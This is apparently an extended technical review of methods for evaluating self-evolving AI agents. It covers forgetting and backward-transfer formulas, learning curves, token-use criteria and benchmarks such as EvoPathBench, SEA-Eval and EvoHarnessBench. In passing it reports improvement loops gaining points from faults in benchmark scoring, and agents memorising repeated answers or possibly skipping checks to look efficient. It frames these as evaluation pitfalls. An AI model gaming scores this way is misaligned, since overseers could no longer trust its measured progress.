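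The choice of agent mattered more. On software repair, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from a starting score of 20.7%, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Lin, Wu and colleagues conclude that moderately capable models benefit most. The pattern is less regular on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-235B gained the least of the six agents (1.1 points) and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most (15.1). Rating each agent by its best result across three improvers also inflates every rating through the winner's curse, which matters most for gains of only 2 or 3 points.

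Records of the SkillsBench attempts help explain why weak agents gained little. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, and a judge model found that Qwen3-32B followed the skill in 14% of those. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded one in 96% of attempts and followed it in 76% of those. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time. An evaluator who finds no gain should therefore check whether the agent used its lessons before concluding that they were bad.

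The improvers may have had similar results either because writing a useful lesson is easy enough for a small model, or because the gain depends little on what the lesson contains, in which case any plausible advice would have worked. One task supports the first explanation. Without a skill, Claude Opus 4.6 left out a necessary filter and scored 0.67. With a skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus itself, it included the filter and scored 1.0. Researchers could test whether this holds more widely by giving the same agents skills of equal length written for unrelated tasks.

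## Learning curves, forgetting and cost over a stream of tasks

Controls can show that experience raised an agent's score between two tests, but not how its performance changed in between. The agent may have learned each new task well while losing part of what it knew before. To score its performance over the whole period, an evaluator needs a grid of results with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each task or group of tasks.

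### Forgetting and backward transfer

Suppose an agent learns three tasks in order. After each one, an evaluator tests a frozen copy of the agent on every task it has learned so far.

| Tested after learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 60 | 75 | – |
| Task 3 | 50 | 70 | 85 |

The final average is 68.3. Another agent, which ends at 68, 68 and 69 and has lost nothing since it learned each task, has the same final average. Backward transfer distinguishes this retentive agent from the forgetful one. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after the agent has learned task i, and let T be the number of tasks. Then

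backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], summed over j = 1 to T − 1

This is ((50 − 80) + (70 − 75)) / 2 = −17.5 for the forgetful agent and zero for the retentive agent. The sum leaves out the last task because the agent learns nothing after it.

Backward transfer also explains how the two agents arrive at the same average:

final average = average score just after learning + (T − 1)/T × backward transfer

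The forgetful agent averaged 80 just after learning each task, but forgetting reduced its final average to 80 − (2/3 × 17.5) = 68.3. The retentive agent averaged only 68.3 just after learning each task. An engineer would therefore work on retention in the forgetful agent and on learning in the retentive one.

A related measure, usually just called forgetting, compares the final score with the best earlier score instead of the first:

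forgetting = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [highest of R(j, j), …, R(T − 1, j), minus R(T, j)], summed over the same tasks

Forgetting in the example is also 17.5, because each task scored highest right after the agent learned it. If the scores on task 1 had been 60, 80 and 50, its backward transfer would be −10 but its forgetting would be 30.

Using the best earlier score brings back the winner's curse, so even an agent that never changes will appear to forget. With a standard deviation of 4 points, about what unchanged DeepSeek agents showed on Trace Evolution Bench, the highest of five earlier scores is on average 4.7 points above the true level, and that gap would be counted as forgetting. Backward transfer is just as noisy but doesn't have this bias. An evaluator can correct for the bias by also calculating forgetting for a no-update baseline and subtracting it.

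The grid also needs a row for the agent before any update. A language model might score 70 on task 1 with no experience. In that case, learning task 1 added 10 points and later learning removed 30, so the agent ended 20 points below where it started.

Filling in the grid is expensive. With 20 tasks, testing every learned task after each step takes 210 tests, while testing only the final agent takes 20. Evaluators can save money by testing at fewer checkpoints, but they may miss a peak in performance.

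### The area under the held-out curve

A held-out curve plots the agent's score on one fixed set of probes at successive checkpoints. The area under the curve reduces it to a single number. If A₀ is the score before any update and Aₜ the score after update t, then over T updates

area = 1/T × Σ ½ × (Aₜ₋₁ + Aₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

Dividing by T makes this the average score over the run. The two invented agents both rose from 40 to 60 over five updates, but the steady agent's area is 50, while the uneven agent, which scored 40, 58, 71, 66, 57 and 60, has an area of 60.4. Anyone who used the agents throughout the run would have got more done with the uneven one, although the area, like the final average, does not show its trouble with spreadsheets.

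The area also depends on the choice of horizontal axis. An agent may gain more from each update than its rival but use ten times as many tokens. It would then have the larger area in a plot against updates, but possibly the smaller one in a plot against tokens.

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) report both the final score and the area in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. They had Claude Code, a coding agent, improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. The agent's instructions included a short statement of values based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The "openness" statement, for instance, was an instruction to prefer bold changes to small, safe ones. They did ten runs per statement on each of six tasks. After each run, a separate scorer tested the program saved in every session on held-out data.

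Liang and colleagues compared each statement with a control in which the agent had no values by pairing every run of one with every run of the other. Their effect size is the share of pairs in which the run with the statement did better minus the share in which the control run did better. When the task was to pack circles into a square, "self-transcendence" had an effect of +0.56 on the final score but −0.08 on the area under the curve. Excluding ties, its runs had the higher final score in 78% of pairs but the larger area under the curve in only 46%. They evidently did no better than the control runs for much of the time and pulled ahead late. A user with time for all 15 sessions might choose this statement, but one who might have to stop early would have little reason to.

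This difference could still be due to chance. It is one of 30 comparisons of final scores, and about 1.5 of those would be expected to pass the 5% significance level even if no statement had any effect. Across all six tasks, the two measures mostly agree. Openness had an effect of +0.38 on the final score and +0.40 on the area, and "conservation", its opposite in the theory, had effects of −0.27 and −0.20.

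The area in this study measures the progress of the program that the agent was writing. The agent kept the same model, harness and instructions, and carried over only the code, tools and notes from earlier sessions. Neither score shows how the programs differed. Liang and colleagues examined the saved code and found that, on one optimisation problem, every openness run ended with a free-cell or graph-cut search, while every conservation run kept a simpler column-based search. They also found that programs written under different values started out similar and grew apart over the run. When they let the agent rewrite its own values on that optimisation problem, the differences in score between value statements shrank to about a third.

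### Retries, updates and final unseen tasks

Many evaluations record the agent's score on each task in a stream as it arrives, rather than repeating a fixed set of probes. This takes no extra tests, but it mixes learning with changes in difficulty. In *EvoLink-Bench*, one framework scored 4.3 points higher with its updates on than off after a quarter of the stream, 4.7 points lower after half and 1.2 points higher at the end. These figures need not mean that the agent learned, forgot and recovered, because each covers a different set of tasks.

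The benchmark has two kinds of stream. In knowledge streams, the agent must remember and apply facts and rules, some of which are later corrected. In capability streams, it practises coding, data analysis or customer service and then faces new tasks that call for the same procedure. It may submit up to three answers per task and gets feedback after a failure. Its lasting state changes only after the last submission.

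With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the first submission passed in 59.7% of attempts, and retries added 6.7 points. With GLM-5.3, the figures were 68.5% and 6.0 points. Only about a quarter of the attempts that were retried eventually passed. In one case, the agent failed the same way on all three submissions because it tested its script only with a temporary setting that would be missing when the user ran it.

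Retries can also hide learning. The benchmark's main score uses the last submission, so an agent that needs three submissions early in the stream and only one later would score the same throughout. Its first-submission pass rate would show the improvement.

The table gives each framework's score with updates on (Evolving) minus its score with its state kept but updates off (Frozen), in points. It also shows whether the framework saved any lessons, according to the benchmark's records of its memory, skills and instructions.

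| Framework | Saved lessons? | DeepSeek, knowledge | DeepSeek, capability | GLM, knowledge | GLM, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | Yes | +15.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +4.9 |
| Prime Agent | Yes | −6.7 | +14.8 | −7.9 | +0.9 |
| Hermes | Able to, but no saved change recorded | +6.4 | +13.9 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| OpenCode | No means of doing so | +2.3 | +6.0 | +3.5 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek Harness (with DeepSeek) or ZCode (with GLM) | No means of doing so | +5.0 | +7.7 | +0.2 | +6.0 |

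The frameworks that saved lessons gained 3.0 points on average, and those that could not save any gained 3.3. Hermes gained 13.9 points in one setting without any recorded change. The experiments used one run per setting, and some runs used different versions of the software, so differences of this size can evidently arise without learning. The results provide little evidence that the saved lessons helped, though they do not show that the lessons were useless.

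Keeping an agent's files and conversations can raise its score more than any update. On the knowledge streams with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenCode scored 45.3 when the benchmark reset it before every task, 81.7 when it kept its state and 87.0 in the Evolving condition. An evaluator who compared only the reset and Evolving scores would credit evolution with the full 41.7-point gain, but 36.4 of those points came from keeping the agent's earlier work.

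The capability streams also include 30 final tasks that the agent has not seen before. An overall lead does not always hold on them:

| Framework and model | Lead on all 144 tasks (points) | Lead on the 30 final tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Auto-Harness, DeepSeek | +1.2 | +13.3 |
| Prime Agent, GLM | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| ZCode, GLM | +6.0 | −0.2 |

The full average includes the tasks from which the agent was still learning, so it can understate what the agent had learned by the end, as may have happened with Adaptive Auto-Harness. But each final task counts for 3.3 points, so its 13.3-point lead amounts to only four tasks, again from a single run. *EvoLink-Bench* proposes, but does not carry out, a better test that runs the same final tasks with a particular lesson and then without it.

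### Abilities lost when the harness grows

An agent can get worse at old tasks even if nobody has changed what it learned. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding tools, skills or specialist helper agents in stages and retesting the agent on earlier tasks. Everything an old task requires stays available, so the only added difficulty is finding it among more alternatives. The benchmark has 17 streams of three to six stages, built from 802 tasks.

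In one part of the study, Ke and colleagues started a new agent at every stage, with the same model and no memory of earlier stages. Any systematic loss on old tasks therefore comes from the larger harness, and they call this loss harness-induced forgetting. The worst backward transfer was −5.3% for added tools, −4.0% for added skills and −34.7% for added helper agents. An overview in the paper gives drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, so the size evidently depends on the method of calculation.

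These are relative changes, which can look large when scores are low. A fall of two percentage points is a relative loss of 33% from a score of 6%, but only about 2% from a score of 90%. The −34.7% comes from a difficult set of 63 tasks. With all the helpers available, the agent solved about 4% of them, or two to three tasks. If the calculation uses pass rates, a single task could account for most of the loss.

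A larger set of office tasks offers better evidence about the cause. In these tasks, a lead agent had to delegate all the work to specialists. As the pool of specialists grew, its choice of which ones to call changed by 13% on the researchers' measure for tasks it still solved, and by 25% for tasks it stopped solving. The main problem was that it dropped specialists that had been part of its earlier success, rather than adding irrelevant new ones.

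People enlarged the harness in this study, but a self-evolving agent that keeps adding to its own skill library may have the same crowding problem. An evaluator could check by hiding the newer entries and retesting the agent on the old tasks. If the score recovers, the old skill is intact, but the agent has trouble finding or choosing it when the newer entries are visible. If the score doesn't recover, a later update may have damaged the skill.

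Ke and colleagues also tested agents that learned at each stage, and found that an agent can have good backward transfer but learn new tasks poorly. With the prompt optimiser GEPA, backward transfer on the difficult tasks was positive as tools were added, but the corresponding relative measure for newly introduced tasks was −28.5%, a poor result that measuring backward transfer alone would not have revealed.

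### Falling token use as a sign of learning

A self-evolving agent may also learn to do the same work with fewer resources, which a success rate does not measure. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEA-Eval* that falling token use is the key sign distinguishing genuine evolution from "pseudo-evolution", in which an agent completes tasks without learning from them.

The benchmark has 32 web and computer tasks. In one type of sequence, the agent does the same task three times and then two variants with, for example, a different website or file name. The table gives the average number of tokens, in thousands, on the 12 easy tasks. All the agents used Claude Opus 4.6 except Codex, which used GPT-5.5.

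| Agent | First time | Second | Third | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |

On individual tasks, OpenClaw used up to 31.2 times as many tokens as GenericAgent, although their overall success rates were about the same. This does not necessarily show a difference in learning, because OpenClaw already used almost ten times as many tokens the first time, when neither agent had any experience of the task. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to OpenClaw resending long prompts without compressing them.

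OpenClaw was classified as a case of pseudo-evolution because its token use hardly fell on a typical task. But its average token use fell by 41% between the first and third attempts, so it must have made large savings on a few tasks. On the second variant, OpenClaw's average was 53% lower than on its first attempt, while GenericAgent's was 30% lower. By the median, however, GenericAgent saved more, at 55%. The classification therefore depends on whether one uses the average or the median. The comparison also lacks a no-update baseline.

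A flat curve can also mean that an agent was efficient from the start. Codex used the fewest tokens on the first attempt, so it had less room to reduce its token use.

The more serious problem is that an agent can use fewer tokens by taking shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenClaw sometimes memorised the answer to a repeated task, so it used extremely few tokens. When they put three unrelated tasks between the first attempt and a repeat, its median token use was 13% lower on the identical task but 22% higher on a variant. GenericAgent's was 35% lower on the identical task and 29% lower on the variant. Falling token use is much better evidence of learning when it carries over to variants. An agent might also use fewer tokens because it has stopped checking its work, and this would lower its success rate only if the tasks included mistakes that those checks used to catch.

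Token use can also rise as an agent gets better. In *EvoHarnessBench*, the tool-using agent solved 30.2% of the office tasks without learning. With MemToolAgent, a method that stores lessons about tools, it solved 38.6% but used about twice as many tokens. On the difficult tasks, MemToolAgent used 17% fewer tokens than an agent without learning, but its average score was lower, at 25.8 compared with 30.0. These results compare methods rather than successive checkpoints, but they show that token use and performance can rise or fall together.

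Jiang and colleagues give two versions of their criterion for pseudo-evolution. The first is met whenever token use fails to fall, whatever the success rate. The second also requires that the success rate has stopped rising. Only the second allows for an agent that learns to solve more tasks by using more tokens, but both would classify an agent that was reliable and used few tokens from the start as stagnant.

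The token counts are not fully comparable. Claude Code and Codex reuse cached prompts, which lowers their counts even if their strategy stays the same. Those two agents and Hermes also had a 15-minute limit per task, and an attempt cut short uses fewer tokens than one that runs to the end.

Formulas built on these counts can also give odd results. One of the benchmark's stability scores rates an agent as stable if its token use barely changes between the second and third attempts, so it penalizes further savings. GenericAgent received the lowest score of the five agents because its use fell by another 19%. The retention score divides the saving between the first two attempts by that same later change, so nearly identical agents can get very different scores. If an agent saves 60% at first and its use then rises by 1%, the ratio is 60. If its use instead falls by 1%, which is the better result,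 the ratio is −60.

A fair cost per task also includes the tokens the agent spends on learning. If writing and testing a new skill takes 500,000 tokens and the skill saves 50,000 tokens per use, it breaks even after ten uses. The skill would look like a waste in a five-task sequence, but over a year of daily work it would save many times the tokens spent on it.

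## Tracking one ability at a time: transfer, retention and revision

An agent's average score over a stream of tasks can stay level while the agent learns one thing and loses another. Lin, Liu and colleagues designed EvoPathBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, to separate these changes. Each of its task streams follows a single ability to test whether the agent applies it to new tasks, retains it through unrelated learning, or revises it when the facts change.

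### A simulated market with controlled rules

All the tasks involve trading one asset. An episode lasts 24 steps, and the agent may place orders at steps 0, 8 and 16. It sees past prices, a public estimate of the asset's value, its own account and the trading limits. In a typical episode, it starts with 10,000 in cash and 20 units of the asset. Its score is

score = final wealth / starting wealth − 1 − 0.01 × violations − 2 × excess drawdown

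A violation is a breach of a trading limit, such as an oversized order. Drawdown is the largest fall in wealth from an earlier peak, and only the part above the permitted level counts. If wealth grows by 0.5% and the agent commits one violation, its score is −0.005.

The published results use an enlarged scale. Even if one unit were a percentage point of starting wealth, a gain of 0.763 would be less than 1% of starting wealth per episode.

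The tasks fall into six families, each with its own market mechanism. In the trend family, prices keep moving in one direction, while in the mean reversion family they return to the asset's underlying value. The other families feature expensive trading, sudden jumps, prices that react to earlier orders, and strict risk limits. The agent never learns which family it is facing.

The benchmark has 1,800 streams, 100 for each combination of a family and one of three stream types. Every stream has five learning episodes, and the agent may update its memory or skills after each one.

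| Stream type | Learning episodes | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Five from one family | New episodes from that family |
| Interference | Two from one family, then three from other families | An episode from the first family, before and after the other three |
| Reversal | Three under one rule, then two under the opposite rule | An episode under the new rule, before and after each of the last two |

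Lin and colleagues test read-only copies of the agent's memory or skills at six checkpoints, numbered 0 to 5. In each run, one model, either Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi-K3, makes the trades and writes the updates.

The study compares a no-update baseline with nine other configurations. One, Context, shows the agent its recent history. Three store lessons in a memory, and five revise written skills. Two of the skill methods check a new version before saving it. SkillOpt writes one edited version and saves it if its average score on internal validation cases is higher than the current version's. SkillBoost writes several versions, discards any that make too many cases worse, and saves the one with the largest average gain.

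Process-level evaluation is expensive. The main experiments used 1.84 billion tokens, which would cost about 36,000 yuan at list prices. Writing the updates took only 6% of the tokens, and running and validating tasks took the rest.

### Five measures and an invented stream

Let Y be the evolving agent's score on a held-out episode, B the baseline's score on the same episode, and Y(off) the evolving agent's score when its saved skill or memory is hidden. Subscripts give the checkpoint.

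| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Capability evolution gain | Y − B |
| State-off effect | Y − Y(off) |
| Retention loss | Y₂ − Y₅ if the score fell, otherwise zero |
| Worst-10% loss | Average of the largest tenth of retention losses |
| Revision gain | Gain at checkpoint 4 or 5, minus gain at checkpoint 3 |

Suppose an agent spends two episodes on trends and the next three on other markets. Its scores on a held-out trend episode are as follows.

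| | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving agent | 5 | 3 |
| Evolving agent, skill hidden | 1 | 1 |
| No-update baseline | 2 | 1 |

The capability evolution gain, the agent's advantage over the baseline, fell by 1, from 3 at checkpoint 2 to 2 at checkpoint 5. The retention loss is larger, at 2, because the baseline also lost 1, even though it had learned nothing it could forget.

The state-off effect is 4 at checkpoint 2 and 2 at checkpoint 5. If it had been near zero, the skill could not explain the agent's lead over the baseline. In this benchmark, an agent with its skill hidden is essentially the baseline, so the difference between its score of 1 and the baseline's 2 is a sign of noise. The test shows whether the saved text affects the score, but showing whether its lessons matter requires a comparison with unrelated experience.

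Averages can hide rare, severe losses. If 16 of 20 streams have no loss and the other four have losses of 1, 1, 8 and 12, the mean loss is 1.1, but the mean over the worst 10% of streams is 10. An operator who runs many copies of an agent may care mainly about the overall mean, but one who relies on a single copy should also look at the worst cases.

Revision gain applies to reversal streams. If the agent's gain over the baseline is −2 before it sees the new rule, 0 after one update and 1 after two, its revision gain is 2 after the first update and 3 after the second.

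### Gains on familiar tasks and losses under shift

The benchmark tests generalisation to similar tasks and to shifted tasks. Similar tasks have new price paths but keep the format and opponents of the learning episodes. Shifted tasks pose the same kind of problem but present the data differently or use different opponents.

| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain on shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
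| SkillOpt | +0.763 | −0.273 |
| SkillGrad | +0.555 | −0.383 |
| SkillBoost | +1.597 | +0.537 |

SkillOpt and SkillGrad improved performance under familiar conditions but reduced it elsewhere, which Lin and colleagues describe as consistent with overfitting. SkillBoost improved performance in both settings, though its advantage was two-thirds smaller under shift. Its state-off effect was 1.238, which supports attributing the gain to the saved skill. Across all tests, six of the nine methods scored below the baseline, mostly by small amounts.

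SkillOpt's result on EvoPathBench looks very different from its original evaluation. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) reports that the method was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. The skills also helped other models, and one written for a maths benchmark helped on another. In that evaluation, however, SkillOpt learned from batches of attempts. The paper warns that single attempts often lead to anecdotal fixes, while batches reveal recurring errors. EvoPathBench provides one episode per update and only five in total, so it shows how the method performs with very little evidence rather than how well it works in general.

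SkillBoost's lead also needs an independent check, because the same seven researchers designed both the method and the benchmark. In their earlier paper, *SkillBoost*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found it better than the alternatives, including SkillOpt. On a tool-use benchmark, their version of SkillOpt lowered Qwen-3.7-max's score from 49.3 to 32.7, while SkillBoost raised it to 52.6. Each team's method performs best in that team's own experiments. This may simply reflect how well researchers know their own methods, but it makes the ranking uncertain.

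The two methods also had unequal budgets in EvoPathBench. SkillBoost used 87 million more tokens than the baseline, and SkillOpt used 36 million more. SkillBoost's overall gain was 46% larger (0.802 compared with 0.551), but SkillOpt gained more per extra token. A fairer comparison would give SkillOpt the same token budget as SkillBoost, to use on more candidates or more validation.

### How much a gain varies with chance and task order

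To measure the variation between runs, Lin and colleagues tested one saved SkillBoost skill 50 times on each of two trend episodes.

| Episode | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Runs worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | +0.817 | 0.912 | 7 of 50 |
| Shifted | −1.860 | 0.468 | 48 of 50 |

On the similar episode, a single run had a 14% chance of showing a loss. The failure on the shifted episode was much more consistent, so chance does not explain it. SkillBoost's average gain under shift is positive, but this skill reliably did harm on the shifted episode.

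The order of the learning episodes mattered even more in a small experiment. SkillOpt's gain was +5.6 with five episodes in their original order, −3.9 with the order reversed, and +0.9 in a third order. SkillBoost's gains were −0.2, +5.9 and +0.6, respectively. The experiment covered only ten update opportunities per order, or two streams' worth, so it is too small to show how large the effect usually is, but it shows that changing the order can reverse a ranking. The main results average over many streams, which should reduce this problem.

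### Lessons from trades that never happened

The published logs for one trend stream, run with Kimi-K3, raise doubts about what some of the agents learned. The price tended to rise in these episodes, so an agent that just kept its 20 units made money. Single-Evidence Memory, which can create a rule from one episode, stored the advice to sell part of the holding when the price is above its estimated value, and listed two episodes as support.

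In both episodes, the memory agent's score exactly matches that of the Context agent, whose orders never went through, so the memory agent evidently sold nothing either. The profit that its rule attributed to a sale came from holding the asset.

An agent using Reflection, another memory method, made a related error. In one of the same episodes, it apparently did sell, and earned 0.29%. It recorded the sale as a success because the return was positive, although holding would have earned 0.32%. To judge the lesson correctly, the agent would have needed to compare its return with the return from holding.

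The trend family is meant to teach the agent to recognise prices that keep moving in one direction, but most of the skills saved in this stream were advice to sell after the price had risen above its estimated value. SkillGrad's skill was mainly about checking that orders go through. A higher score on held-out trend episodes would therefore not prove that the agent had learned to recognise trends. The benchmark controls which market the agent faces, but evaluators still need to read the saved skills to find out what the agent learned.

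### Whether the pattern extends beyond trading

Lin and colleagues chose trading because a simulator can change the rules precisely and replay the same market. They also expect financial data to be rare in language models' training data. The design could work in other fields, but they have not yet tried it there. Trading is unusually noisy, so a good decision can lose money, and lessons may be harder to extract than in coding, where a test either passes or fails.

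*EvoAgentBench* (2026) measures transfer on tasks other than simulated markets. It links tasks that need the same reusable operation, such as a debugging procedure, and tests the agent only on tasks that share an operation with its training tasks. Its transfer gain is the agent's score after learning minus the score of an agent that has not evolved. No automatic method had a positive transfer gain in every setting, so transfer is unreliable on these tasks too.

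### Rare losses, large losses and noise

On interference streams, SkillOpt's performance declined less often than the baseline's, but its worst losses were far larger. The last three columns of this table break down the average change between checkpoints 2 and 5, which equals the mean gain minus the mean loss.

| Method | Share with a loss | Worst-10% loss | Mean loss | Average change | Mean gain |
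|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-update baseline | 23.6% | 7.5 | 0.93 | −0.08 | 0.84 |
| Context | 14.8% | 2.0 | 0.24 | +0.32 | 0.56 |
| SkillX | 10.6% | 2.4 | 0.26 | +0.23 | 0.50 |
| SkillOpt | 20.8% | 12.7 | 1.45 | −0.72 | 0.73 |
| SkillBoost | 21.3% | 5.8 | 0.72 | +0.86 | 1.58 |

The baseline stores nothing, so its losses can't be forgetting. They come from variation between runs, and its gains almost cancel them out. Retention loss includes only the losses, so this variation looks like forgetting.

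If an agent's true ability stays the same and its change in score is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, its mean loss will be about 0.4s and its worst-10% loss about 1.75s. An agent with s = 3 would therefore have losses of about 1.2 and 5.3, while one with s = 1 would have losses of about 0.4 and 1.75. Although neither agent has forgotten anything, the second appears to retain its ability three times as well.

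Context and SkillX have the smallest losses in the table but also the smallest gains, so their scores may just change less. Lin and colleagues note that both failed to gain on shifted tasks, so their low losses do not indicate successful learning.

Subtracting the baseline's average change gives a fairer measure because it counts rises and falls equally. SkillOpt's problem remains after this correction, since its change was 0.64 worse than the baseline's. SkillBoost's change was 0.95 better than the baseline's.

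The difference in how often SkillOpt and the baseline lost ground could easily be due to chance. All the published percentages match whole numbers out of 216, so each method probably had 216 comparisons. If so, SkillOpt had 45 losses and the baseline 51, a gap of 2.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 4. The main experiment also probably used only a sample of the 600 interference streams.

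A worst-10% loss would then be an average over about 22 comparisons, so a few extreme episodes could account for much of the gap between 12.7 and 7.5. Lin and colleagues emphasise that losses are concentrated in a minority of paths, but the baseline shows a similar pattern. Its worst tenth accounts for about 80% of its total loss, compared with 87% for SkillOpt, so the size of SkillOpt's losses is more informative than their concentration.

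The published breakdown is also inconsistent. The mean loss should equal the share of comparisons with a loss multiplied by the average size of those losses. For SkillOpt, that is 0.208 × 5.63 = 1.17, but the reported mean is 1.45. Averaging within groups of streams before combining them could explain the difference. Until the cause is known, the split between frequency and severity is only approximate.

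A retention test also works only if the agent has learned something by checkpoint 2. SkillBoost often keeps its current skill instead of saving a new one, and in the logged trend stream it saved nothing until the fifth update. In an interference stream, an agent that had saved nothing by checkpoint 2 would have no skill to lose, and a later rise in its score would reflect new learning rather than retention.

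An evaluator could restrict the test to agents that had a real gain at checkpoint 2. Selecting agents by their scores on the retention episode would favour those that scored well by luck, and their scores would tend to fall afterwards. The evaluator should therefore use a separate set of episodes to select the agents.

### Replacing a rule that no longer holds

In reversal streams, an agent that has learned the old rule well may do badly under the new one, at least until it revises what it knows. This table shows each method's gain over the baseline on episodes under the new rule.

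| Method | Before any counterevidence | After one update | After two updates | Revision gain after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.628 | −0.157 | +0.088 | +0.716 |
| SkillGrad | −0.328 | +0.214 | +0.291 | +0.619 |
| SkillOpt | +0.025 | −0.559 | +0.439 | +0.414 |
| SkillBoost | −0.283 | +0.383 | +0.001 | +0.284 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.189 | −0.445 | +0.414 | +0.225 |
| SkillX | +0.005 | −0.055 | +0.191 | +0.186 |

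None of the revision effects is statistically significant after Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs many tests. The table therefore does not establish that any method can revise an outdated rule, or that one method does so better than another.

The ranking by revision gain would be misleading even with less noise. Single-Evidence Memory has the largest gain because it started lowest, but it ended well below SkillOpt and Trace2Skill. A low starting score might mean the agent had learned the old rule, that its memory was generally harmful, or that it was unlucky. In the last case, its score would tend to recover without any revision. An agent that never learned the old rule would have nothing to revise, so its gain would be near zero however well it can adapt.

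The intermediate checkpoint shows changes that the two-update gain misses. SkillBoost did best after one update, then lost almost all of its lead. SkillOpt and Trace2Skill got worse at first and recovered only after the second update. If these patterns held up in a larger study, they would matter to a user whose market changes often, because an agent that needs two episodes to recover may never catch up.

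One SkillBoost update shows how a safeguard against forgetting can block revision. Just after the rule changed, the method tested candidate skills on earlier tasks and on the new one. These are the gains for three candidates over having no skill.

| Candidate | Earlier tasks | New task | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.680 | +3.380 | +0.335 |
| B | −2.936 | +12.141 | +0.833 |
| C | +5.292 | −8.924 | +1.738 |

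SkillBoost rejected all three candidates. It accepts a candidate only if fewer than 25% of the validation cases get worse, and each of these made at least one case worse. The averages imply that there were only four cases, three earlier and one new, so making one case worse reached the 25% limit and was enough for rejection.

Without the limit, the method would have saved candidate C, which had the highest average but was worst under the new rule. Choosing by only the two most recent tasks would have picked B, the best on the new task, but that policy would also discard old abilities that are still useful. The method cannot determine from scores alone whether a loss on an earlier task is forgetting or the necessary removal of an outdated rule. It also needs information about whether that task still represents future work.

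### Good candidates that the loop does not choose

Lin and colleagues then examined the updates themselves, using a generic procedure for revising skills. At each update, they tested the current skill and every candidate on unseen episodes that were not used to choose which one to save. The results show how the saved skill performed and whether a better candidate was available.

Raising the number of candidates from one to four improved the best available candidate by 0.496. The gap between the best candidate and the one the procedure saved also grew by 0.163. The final agent gained 0.186 on similar tasks but lost 1.463 on shifted ones. The wider search evidently found skills that looked good in validation but suited only familiar conditions.

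They also compared an open acceptance rule with a safeguarded one, which requires validation results to improve and limits how many cases may get worse.

| Measure | Open | Safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Validation agrees with the unseen test | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that improve performance | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Beneficial candidates selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Harmful acceptances | 12.4% | 6.2% |
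| Missed improvements | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved harmful acceptances but missed improvements in 16.5% of cases. They did not make validation better at predicting performance on unseen episodes. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards helped mainly by accepting fewer updates.

In the experiment that varied the rule, the share of updates saved fell by 61 percentage points, so the number saved fell by at least 61%. If harmful acceptances are measured as a share of all decisions, their number fell by only half. An accepted update would then be more likely to do harm than before, as well as more likely to help. Many of the updates saved under the open rule apparently made no difference either way.

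The open rule's zero missed improvements makes it look better than it was, because it still failed to select almost half of the beneficial candidates. It seems to have no misses because it saves some candidate, even the wrong one, instead of keeping the current skill.

Accepting fewer changes still worked better here. With safeguards, the agent's gain rose by 0.368 on similar tasks and 1.420 on shifted ones, its retention loss fell by 0.300, and both revision gains rose. The harm the safeguards prevented must have outweighed the improvements they missed.

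Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report a similar benefit outside trading. They replaced SkillOpt's acceptance rule with a stricter one and left its method of proposing changes alone. If a candidate newly solves w validation items and breaks ℓ that the current skill solves, SAGE accepts it only if all of these hold:

- w is greater than λ × ℓ, where λ is at least 1 and sets how much a broken item counts.
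- The balance of wins and losses passes a significance test. With λ = 1, eight wins and no losses would pass at the usual 5% level, while five wins and three losses would not.
- The broken items are no more than a set share of those the current skill solves.

SkillOpt's own rule caused failures on between 2.4% and 45.6% of the items already solved, depending on the model and benchmark. SAGE lowered this rate in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the remaining one. It also had the highest final score in all 20, with an average lead of 8.7 points over SkillOpt.

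Some of the breakages may be noise, as with EvoPathBench's baseline, because a model can solve an item once and fail it on another attempt with the same skill. The experiment has no unchanged skill for comparison. Many of the largest score gains also came from LiveMathematicianBench and OfficeQA, where Zeng and colleagues found that loops could gain points from faults in the scoring. Still, the consistent direction across 20 settings is good evidence that SkillOpt accepts revisions too readily.

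Hu and Tang found the opposite in loops with only 16 selection items, where making acceptance stricter with a significance test discarded most of the available gain. Whether a strict rule helps depends on how much harm bad updates do and how well the validation set can identify good ones. Wang and colleagues found that SAGE helped most on the benchmarks where SkillOpt broke the most items.

Repeated tests are another possible remedy. *SkillSpec* (2026) describes a method that generates four kinds of candidate, which respectively repair failures, preserve what works, simplify the skill and rewrite it. The method runs each finalist several times on the same validation tasks. It accepts a finalist only if the combined gain is large enough and no single run falls below a set minimum.

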